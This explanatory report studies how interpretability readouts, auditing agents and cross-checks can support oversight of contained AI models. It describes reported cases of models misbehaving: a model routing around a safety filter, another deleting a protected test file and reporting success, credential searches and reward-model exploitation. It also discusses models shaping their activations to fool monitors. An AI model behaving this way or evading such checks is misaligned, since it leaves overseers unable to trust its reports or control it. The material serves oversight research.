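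Researchers could test this directly by showing two groups the same sentence, telling one that the model wrote it and the other that an interpretability tool produced it from the model's activations. Any difference in belief would come from the label. The interpretability label could also reduce trust, especially among experts who know how often these tools are wrong.

### Alarms that people may not act on

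Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has the opposite concern. Its *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone probably won't persuade people to take strong action, such as withdrawing the model from use. One of its examples is a deception probe whose score rises when researchers give a model a fake opportunity to escape. Redwood Research expects that even if the probe rested on excellent research, decision-makers would want to see the model do something harmful that they could understand for themselves.

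Internal evidence could still be useful in several ways, even if the argument is right. It could lead researchers to an input that makes the model behave badly, or help them decide whether an act of sabotage was deliberate. Staff who believed the evidence could take easy precautions, and a company could commit in advance to act on a particular result. But Redwood offers only a judgement about how people would react, without data. One reader of the post replied that interpretability researchers should take it as a challenge to explain their findings better.

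Overseers could therefore make both mistakes, accepting reassuring readouts and discounting alarming ones. None of these studies tested this hypothesis, but it is plausible. A reassuring readout agrees with a model's good behaviour and with what the laboratory probably hopes to find, so nobody has much reason to ask for more evidence. An alarming readout from a model that has behaved well contradicts the other evidence, and acting on it could be expensive. Some scepticism about alarms is reasonable, since probes do raise false ones.

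If overseers discount too many alarms, the cost could be high. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 20 of the 780 with clean readouts were unsafe, as were 180 of the 220 with bad ones. Suppose the laboratory releases every model with a clean readout, but also dismisses half of the bad readouts at random and releases those models too. It then releases 890 models, and

P(unsafe | released) = (20 + 90) / (780 + 110) ≈ 12%.

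The risk would have been 2.6% if the laboratory had acted on every bad readout. Dismissing half of them raises the risk about as much as in the earlier case, where half of the unsafe models could produce clean readouts as often as safe models do, even though no model in this example has shaped its readout.

Some evidence points against the hypothesis. When Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanation mentioned race and gender, only 10% of the students who saw it trusted the model, although it also included the two facts they wanted. But the students could see the problem at once, and they lost nothing by rejecting the model. A better test would give experienced overseers reassuring and alarming readouts of equal reliability, penalize delay, and measure whether both kinds changed their minds by the same amount.

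## Do automated interpretability agents filter the channel?

People can misread a readout in either direction, so a laboratory might give its readouts to an automated interpretability agent and show people only the conclusions. Such an agent is another AI system that runs interpretability tools, reads their results and reports to people. Laboratories developed these agents mainly to save time, because a model produces far more readouts than anyone can read. An agent would also change a contained model's output channel, because the overseer would see the agent's report instead of the readouts.

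### From labelling neurons to running an audit

Early systems only labeled individual neurons. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a short label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, after seeing pieces of text along with the neuron's activity on each token. A language model then predicted the neuron's activity from the label alone, and the label's score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activity. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that they accounted for most of what strongly activated the neuron, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later found that even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates, and found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the labels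 implied.

GPT-4 could not choose which texts it saw, but *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) let a model design its own experiments. The agent, MAIA, used a version of GPT-4 that could process images, and it wrote small programs to test neurons in image-recognition networks. If a neuron responded to bow ties, MAIA could generate pictures of a pet and a child wearing one to test whether the response depended on the wearer. Its descriptions often predicted a neuron's response to new images about as well as human experts' descriptions did.

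MAIA still needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions based on too few images. To reduce these errors, its designers let it use a separate instance of GPT-4, without access to the earlier experiments, to describe what the images had in common.

More recent agents audit whole models. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three. An investigator studies a model through conversation, training data and interpretability tools. An evaluation agent writes tests for a behaviour that researchers specify, and a red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations to look for worrying behaviour. Anthropic used the investigator and the red-teaming agent on Claude Opus 4 before its release. The red-teaming agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

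### What a filter removes

The argument for an agent as a filter is that the overseer can learn no more about the model's state than the agent passes on. Information theory makes this precise. Let X be the contained model's internal state, Y everything the agent sees of it, and Z the agent's report. The mutual information I(X; Z) is the number of bits that the report provides about the state, on average. If the report depends on the state only through what the agent saw, then

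I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

By the data-processing inequality, processing a readout can preserve or lose information about the model but cannot add any.

The report's format sets a second limit. If the agent can send only N different reports, then I(X; Z) ≤ log₂ N. Suppose the agent reads the 500-token NLA paragraph from the release example, which could carry up to about 8,300 bits. It must then choose one of eight verdicts that the operators wrote in advance, such as "no concern found", "signs of deception" or "inspect by hand". Its report carries at most

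log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

The true figure would usually be lower, because some verdicts are much more common than others. If the agent chose "no concern found" 93% of the time and each of the other seven verdicts 1% of the time, a verdict would carry about 0.56 bits on average.

The operators chose every word that can appear, so the contained model might affect which verdict the overseer sees but couldn't add its own message.

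An agent can also pass on more information if it gives more verdicts. At 3 bits per verdict, an agent that judged each of 50 activations from a transcript separately could pass on 150 bits, while one that combined them into a single verdict could pass on only 3 bits.

All this assumes that the overseer sees nothing else from the model. In the release example, the overseer has also read the model's own account of the failed repair. The verdict still adds at most 3 bits to what the overseer knows, but the model's account has no such limit and could carry a persuasive message instead. The same problem arises if a colleague pastes a striking sentence from the NLA text into an email.

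An agent also has the practical advantage that its error rate is easier to measure than a human reader's. Anthropic points out that people can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt, whereas a laboratory can start many copies of an agent from an identical state. The laboratory can therefore measure how often the agent reaches the wrong verdict on models with known faults, but it couldn't put a human overseer through hundreds of release decisions under the same conditions.

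The inequality also limits what an agent can achieve. If an unsafe model has shaped its activations so that the verbaliser writes the same paragraph as it would for a safe model, no agent that reads only that paragraph can tell the two models apart. An agent may still help the overseer, because the inequality limits how much information gets through, not how much of it a person understands. A person might learn more from one correct verdict than from a graph with tens of thousands of edges.

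### What still gets through

In this arrangement, a language model still has to read the whole paragraph. Text can divert such models from their task, as planted instructions sometimes did in Gao's experiment. A contained model would first have to get an instruction into the readout, which is much harder. But an agent with access to other software could do more damage than a misled reader, so Lampson's rule about confining any program that a confined program calls also applies to the agent.

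The agent itself may also be untrustworthy. Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025) report in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* that language models labelling features could mislead an overseeing model while their labels still scored well. A laboratory would therefore be unwise to treat high explanation scores as proof that an agent is honest, especially if the agent is a copy of the model under study.

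A filter does little against false reassurance because "no concern found", like the green light, can determine whether a release goes ahead but gives the overseer nothing to check. Someone who reads the NLA paragraph could at least notice if it contradicted the transcript.

Fixed verdicts also can't describe a problem that nobody expected. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's text suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A list of eight verdicts written in advance would probably not have included this problem, and an agent restricted to the list could at best have answered "inspect by hand".

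For this reason, most auditing agents write free text, which widens the channel again. A 300-word report is about 400 tokens, so it could carry up to about 6,600 bits, not much less than the original paragraph could. Good reports also quote their evidence. If the agent quotes a striking sentence from the NLA's text, the overseer reads, with the agent's endorsement, what the filter was supposed to hold back.

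Operators could compromise by showing the full text only after a bad verdict. A model trying to get people to read its message would then have to look suspicious first, which would make persuasion harder. The rule would not hinder a model that was only trying to get a clean verdict.

### An audit with a known answer

How well an agent filters the channel depends on how often its conclusions are right. The most relevant test uses the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploits flaws in its reward model, the system that scored its answers during training. The invented Oxford study in its training documents listed 52 supposed flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Later training taught the model to act on 47 of them. An auditor wins by discovering that the model knows about these flaws and exploits them. Noticing that it put chocolate in an omelette recipe isn't enough.

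In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), three of four research teams found a model's hidden objective. Anthropic's investigator agent later found it in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. The rate rose to 42% when an outer program combined the findings of many runs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose that model because it didn't know the published account of the game. The agent could always talk to the altered model, and the researchers varied its other tools. Anthropic gives the success rates for agents without training data:

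| What the agent had besides conversation | Result |
|---|---|
| No NLA and no training data, even with other interpretability tools | Under 3% of runs succeeded |
| An NLA but no training data | 12% to 15% succeeded |
| Search of the early training documents, which included the Oxford study | Search alone worked well, and an NLA added nothing |
| Search of all the training data, including the later stages | Less success than with the early documents alone, though an NLA helped |

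In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA over the reply. The NLA's text described the chocolate as an example of a known reward-model bias. NLAs mainly helped an agent connect one behaviour to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. Some of that help may have come from the verbaliser's inherited knowledge, but the agent reached the right answer either way.

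The agents with the most training data did worse than those with only the early documents because they mostly searched data from the later stages of training. They seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from those stages. Agents that had only the early documents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. This failure is worrying for an overseer who relies on an agent's report, because the agent had access to the evidence, and a report of an unsuccessful search would not necessarily show which documents the agent had neglected.

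Another AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, decided which reports had succeeded by grading them against fixed criteria. Two of the researchers had graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the criteria until the grader agreed with them, so its agreement on those 22 is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. They also added a rule that credited evidence from the model's internals, because an earlier version had undervalued it. The change is reasonable, since an auditor may find the truth by any route, but it favours agents with an NLA.

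Even with an NLA, agents without training data missed the cause in at least 85% of runs. Suppose a laboratory let such an agent clear every model in which it found no hidden motive, and suppose the agent never raised a false alarm. If 20% of models were unsafe, as in the earlier examples, then

P(unsafe | cleared) = (0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 17.5%.

The agent's approval would have lowered the risk only from 20% to 17.5%. An agent that only had to judge whether something was wrong would probably do better, because identifying the exact cause is harder. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and treats the results with caution.

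### Do agents make good use of readouts?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader basis for judging these agents than one altered model, because it includes 56. The researchers trained versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to admit it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and an AI classifier counted the run as a success if any of them was right.

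With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It used another AI model to write many varied passages, which the model under study then continued. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. Tools that helped on easy models often lowered the success rate on harder ones.

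Some of these tools had done well in tests without an agent. Sheshadri and colleagues say the benefit disappeared because agents used the tools too little, had trouble separating useful results from noise, or saw the right evidence but failed to turn it into a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, similarly reports that activation oracles have not given agents clear gains. The data-processing inequality sets only an upper limit on how much information an agent can pass on. These agents seem to have fallen well short of that limit, and a filter like this blocks evidence along with any persuasion.

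An agent can also reach the right answer without learning it from the readout. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain parts of language models that researchers had already studied. The agent made 6,382 tool calls across six tasks, and its explanations often matched the published ones. But a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered once did about as well. Haklay and colleagues found signs that the model had memorised at least one of the published studies, and it could guess some other answers from superficial clues.

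This kind of guess is dangerous when an agent serves as a filter. An agent that knows models often recognise tests could report that a contained model recognised one, even if it found no sign of this in the model's activations. The report would sound well informed and might be correct, but it would give the overseer no evidence about the model awaiting release.

The published answers weren't always reliable either. One study had described a part of a small model as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Some of the agent's apparent errors may therefore have been improvements on the human explanation, which makes agents hard to grade when the only reference answer is someone else's interpretation.

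### Would another company's model make different mistakes?

A laboratory could use two agents and clear a model only if both approve. Suppose agents A and B each clear 10% of unsafe models. Of the 200 unsafe models in the earlier example, A would clear 20. If B's mistakes were independent of A's, B would catch 18 of those 20, and 2 would get through. If B instead cleared half of those 20, 10 would get through.

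Choosing agents from different companies may not prevent them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers from more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

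Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the difference was modest. After allowing for other factors such as accuracy, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. On the larger one, sharing a basic design added another 8 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. Kim and colleagues cite research by Goel and others that reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. This pattern makes it harder for a laboratory to find two highly capable agents with unrelated blind spots.

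These figures don't measure how often two agents would clear the same unsafe model. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. If agents can only clear or reject a model, two agents that are both wrong about it always agree, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong. The study also used exam questions and ratings of job applications, and audits may differ a good deal from exams. None of the studies described here measured how far auditing agents from different companies share mistakes.

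Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistakes. The effect was particularly strong for models from the judge's own company. In the NLA audit, the altered model, the agent and the grader were all versions of Claude. The grader could, however, compare the agent's report with a known answer, because the researchers had planted the hidden motive themselves. An agent reviewing another agent's report on a real contained model would have no such answer.

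Even agents with completely unrelated blind spots would share an error that was already in the readout. If the contained model had shaped its activations to produce the deception score of 0.08, agents from two companies would both receive 0.08. In symbols, if two agents produce reports Z₁ and Z₂ from the same readout Y, then

I(X; Z₁, Z₂) ≤ I(X; Y),

and the same limit holds for a hundred agents. More agents can correct one another's misreadings of a score, but to discover that the score itself is misleading, at least one of them needs evidence from somewhere else.

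## How can researchers check a readout before acting on it?

A check on a readout is useful only if it could have shown the readout to be wrong. Researchers therefore need to work out what else should be true if the readout is right, then look for it, preferably in evidence that the same mistake couldn't affect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in three investigations of Claude Opus 4.6, though their checks varied greatly in strength.

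### Checks on three NLA readouts

The NLA referred to a Russian speaker in one of the English conversations that Claude unexpectedly answered in Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the NLA's references to Russian began before that word appeared, so the word alone doesn't explain them. Claude also still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

Researchers took five transcripts, in each of which Claude had switched to a different language, and counted how often the NLA's text mentioned each language. The text mentioned the language Claude was about to use well before the switch, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. If the verbaliser simply tended to mention foreign languages, the counts would have been similar across languages.

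The researchers suspected that half-translated training examples caused the switching, and later found such examples. Finding none would have counted against that explanation, though Claude might still have taken the user for a Russian speaker. This is the strongest of the three checks because a fault in the NLA couldn't have put those examples in the training data. To prove that the examples caused the switching, researchers would have to train the model without them and see whether the switching stopped.

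The second investigation concerned the rigged code tool. Claude ignored the tool's wrong result and reported an answer it had apparently worked out beforehand. The attribution graph could have refuted this account, but it showed signs of the right answer before the tool call, and it did not show that the tool's result had more influence than that answer on what Claude reported.

However, the graph didn't show whether Claude was deceptive. The prompt had told Claude that users couldn't see the tool's output, so hiding the conflict would have been easy. The NLA's text mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer, and the researchers took this to mean that Claude noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. This conclusion depends on the NLA alone, because a model could work out an answer early and also decide to conceal a conflict.

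For the planned rhyme, the researchers changed the model itself. They used the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the NLA's text to alter Claude's activation h at the end of the poem's first line:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = ĥ(edited text) − ĥ(original text).

The subtraction cancels errors that the reconstructor makes in both versions, and α sets the strength of the change. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the original activation. At that strength and above, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit".

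The edit changed the rhyme only about half the time, and some couplets came out garbled. If the rhyme had never changed, the researchers would have had no causal evidence that the NLA had described something Claude used. But that failure would have been hard to interpret, because the plan might have been stored at another layer. When they replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme in Opus 4.6 didn't change at all. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used the layer in which earlier research had found the planning.

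Even the successes may not show that Claude had been planning a rhyme. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might have just made Claude more likely to write that word. A related experiment avoids this problem because its edit didn't name an answer. Claude was asked for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and altered Claude's activation at one token to match. This produced more odd answers than a random change did. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

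### Stating the question first

A long transcript gives an NLA thousands of chances to produce an alarming sentence. A reader who starts without a question can pick the most striking sentence and build an explanation around it. Researchers can prevent this by writing down, before they read the output, what they are looking for, how often it should appear in harmless transcripts, and what result would change their minds.

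Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a partial version of this practice. During training, Anthropic monitored features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. It chose most of the concepts in advance and added others it noticed along the way. The monitor flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.

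A threshold like this produces false alarms by design. If a laboratory monitored 20 independent features, it would flag 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of ordinary transcripts. Anthropic therefore used Claude to group the flagged transcripts and discard uninteresting groups, such as those where the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. Staff then reviewed the most worrying groups.

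Researchers can state their question first and still make unexpected discoveries. They can use one set of transcripts to find a hypothesis and another to test it, as long as they decide on the test before looking at the second set. This lets them test ideas that nobody would have thought to ask about, such as whether Claude believed its user was secretly Russian.

Researchers should also test whoever reads the results. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked an AI judge to compare pairs of NLA texts and pick the one from a run in which a user's opinion had changed the model's answer. To test the judge, Sood added an unusual word to every text from those runs and to none of the others. The judge could have got every pair right by noticing the word, but it missed it. If such a judge finds no problem in a readout, that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

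### Comparing tools that make different mistakes

Sood's main experiment shows how a second tool can reveal what the first leaves out. Sood put the same questions to a Qwen model and a Gemma model with and without pressure, such as a stranger's stated preference, then used a simple text classifier to infer what had happened from the released NLAs' descriptions. On opinion-survey questions, the classifier scored at least 0.98 at identifying the model's answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also did well at identifying which answer the pressure favoured, but scored only about 0.58 to 0.60 at detecting whether the pressure had changed the model's answer.

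A linear probe trained on the same activations scored 0.06 to 0.28 higher than the classifier on that last question, so the activations contained information about the influence that the classifier couldn't recover from the text. An overseer who read only the text might have concluded that the pressure made no difference. On another dataset, the classifier scored 0.83 to 0.92, but that dataset had only 32 distinct claims, so repeated wording may have raised its scores.

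Sood also added to the NLA texts a sentence stating whether the influence had worked. The reconstructor did no better with the true sentence than with its opposite. Training had therefore done little to reward the verbaliser for mentioning the influence, and a different prompt might not fix the omission.

When tools disagree, comparing their readouts can also lead to a more careful conclusion than either would support alone. In one test of an early version of Mythos Preview, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting in a script. The model accepted that the filter was right, then planned to have the user add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the plan, but the verbaliser's text described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the model knew it was getting around a check but didn't necessarily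 think this was wrong.

A plausible explanation for a disagreement between readouts may still be wrong. In another case, the model deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. At about 10% of tokens, the verbaliser's text referred to someone grading the work, but no feature showed this. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser because the references were so frequent, and suspected that its set of features was too small to include one for grading. That may be right, but the prompt had mentioned a reward, so the verbaliser could have been repeating a reasonable guess.

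### Changing the model and watching what it does

Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts of a grader affected the model's behaviour in that case. A readout can describe a real internal state that has no effect on the behaviour in question. Researchers can check for this by intervening on the state and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

An experiment on Mythos Preview shows that a feature's name isn't enough to interpret its activity. The model had searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse the task as unsafe. Weakening it also reduced the searching, because the model then carried on by ordinary means without considering the search. Activity in this feature could therefore accompany either a dangerous action or the caution that prevents one.

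Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can create an effect that doesn't occur in normal use. Researchers should therefore compare the intervention's effect with the effects of random changes of similar strength, and look for the same pattern in the model's unaltered behaviour.

Anthropic weakened the representations of being tested or monitored in an early version of Mythos Preview, and compared the effects with those of random changes. The model then misbehaved somewhat more in simulated conversations, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. The effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. Recognising tests thus seems to have made some of the model's behaviour look better, but not by enough to explain its good results in general.

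In the release example, the overseer has two explanations for why the model admitted its failed repair, and both fit the existing readouts. More readouts that fit both won't help. The laboratory needs checks on which the explanations disagree:

| Check | If the model is honest in general | If it was honest because it recognised a test |
|---|---|---|
| Give it similar repairs that look like ordinary work | It still admits failures | It hides some failures |
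| Weaken its representation of being tested | It admits failures about as often | It admits fewer failures |
| Strengthen that representation on ordinary-looking repairs | Little changes | It admits more failures |

If the model hid failures in the ordinary-looking repairs, that would be strong evidence that it isn't generally honest, whatever the readouts showed. Continued honesty would be less conclusive, because the model might have recognised those tests too. The interventions help with this, but they could miss the relevant state or damage the model's reasoning in some other way.

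### When several tools agree

Agreement between tools is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to be wrong at the same time. In the earlier example, 20% of models were unsafe, and a readout looked clean for 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. Suppose the laboratory adds a second tool with the same error rates and independent mistakes. If both readouts are clean, then

P(unsafe | both clean) = (0.2 × 0.10²) / (0.2 × 0.10² + 0.8 × 0.95²) ≈ 0.3%.

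One clean readout reduced the risk only to 2.6%, and a second would reduce it to about 0.3% if the tools made independent mistakes. But suppose that one in ten unsafe models has shaped its activations so that every tool responds to it as it would to a safe model. The risk after two clean readouts is then about 2.7%, but an overseer who assumed independent mistakes would still estimate it at about 0.3%.

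Adding more tools hardly helps. They would eventually catch nearly all the unsafe models that hadn't shaped their activations, but they couldn't distinguish the others from safe models. However many tools agreed, the risk would stay above

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

This is a worst case, because it assumes the same shaping works against every tool. Ji-An and colleagues found that when models tried to change one direction in their activations, they also disturbed others. A model that lowered a deception probe's score might therefore leave traces that a tool at another layer could detect. It makes sense to use tools that read different layers and tokens, and to take disagreements between them seriously.

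In the case of the rigged arithmetic tool, the NLA and the attribution graph used different methods to examine the same model's internal states. Their agreement makes an accidental error in either method less likely, but it would be much weaker evidence against the model having shaped those states to influence the readouts. The faulty training examples are better evidence here because Claude couldn't have changed them through its activations. Logs of a model's actions have the same advantage if the model can't alter them.

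### What decided the releases in 2026?

Readouts of the models' internals played a supporting part in the reasons Anthropic published for its main decisions about these models in 2026. The company decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because tests had shown that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. That decision didn't depend on what the model might be thinking.

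Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use the model widely. Interpretability researchers took part, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model also considers evidence from training, experience with earlier models, and abilities such as keeping secrets. It includes the risk of "Goodharting", in which a measure becomes less informative because people have optimised for it.

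Readouts mattered more for interpreting behaviour Anthropic had already seen. Behavioural tests showed that Claude Mythos 5, a later model, sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic then used interpretability to conclude that the model was aware that these actions broke the rules, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation.

The same was true when Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 changed the rating from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

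Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) bases its public case for the model's safety mainly on an automated audit of the model's behaviour in thousands of simulated situations, along with outside testing. One outside tester, the research organisation METR (2026), examined how the model might speed up AI research and didn't try to assess its alignment. METR's testing therefore doesn't independently confirm anything a readout suggested about the model's motives.

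Anthropic doesn't publish a formula for combining its evidence, so it is hard to tell how much weight the internal evidence carried. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later system card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls such risk judgements "a function of vibes", though he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low. None of these decisions shows Anthropic using a readout to override reassuring behaviour or to clear a model whose behaviour looked bad.

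### What to do about a dangerous thought

Even a well-checked readout may not tell developers how to fix the model, because detecting thoughts of deception doesn't show how to give the model better preferences. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, a supplement to their book on the dangers of advanced AI, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that training a model until the readout stops flagging such thoughts might only teach it to hide them. They argue that an AI whose preferences differ from its operators' would get more of what it wants by subverting them, so any system good at spotting advantages will tend to notice this one.

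Researchers can use a finding to decide where to look next. The NLA's text about Russian led researchers to the faulty examples in Claude's training data. In a similar case, Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview showed that a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model emptied some files it had been asked to delete. The deletion tool was missing because of a bug in the training task, and rewarding the workaround could have taught the model to ignore restrictions. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found through this monitoring. It never used the features' activity directly as a training signal, which avoids the most obvious way of teaching a model to evade the monitoring.

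These successes are only a partial answer, because both problems had specific causes that people could find and correct. When Anthropic tried to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour had increased during training, it had trouble tracing them to general changes inside the model. Simple searches of the training data for key phrases or commands worked better. If a model had developed its own reasons to deceive people, its training data might contain no faulty examples to remove.

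A laboratory can decide to keep a model isolated without knowing how to repair it. If the model in the release example hid failures whenever the work looked ordinary, the overseer could refuse to release it, return to an earlier version or restrict its tools. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers would stop when an alarm went off, and Redwood Research doubts that internal evidence alone would persuade them to. Behaviour that confirmed the readout would make the case for stopping easier to understand, and the laboratory can look for it while the model is still contained.
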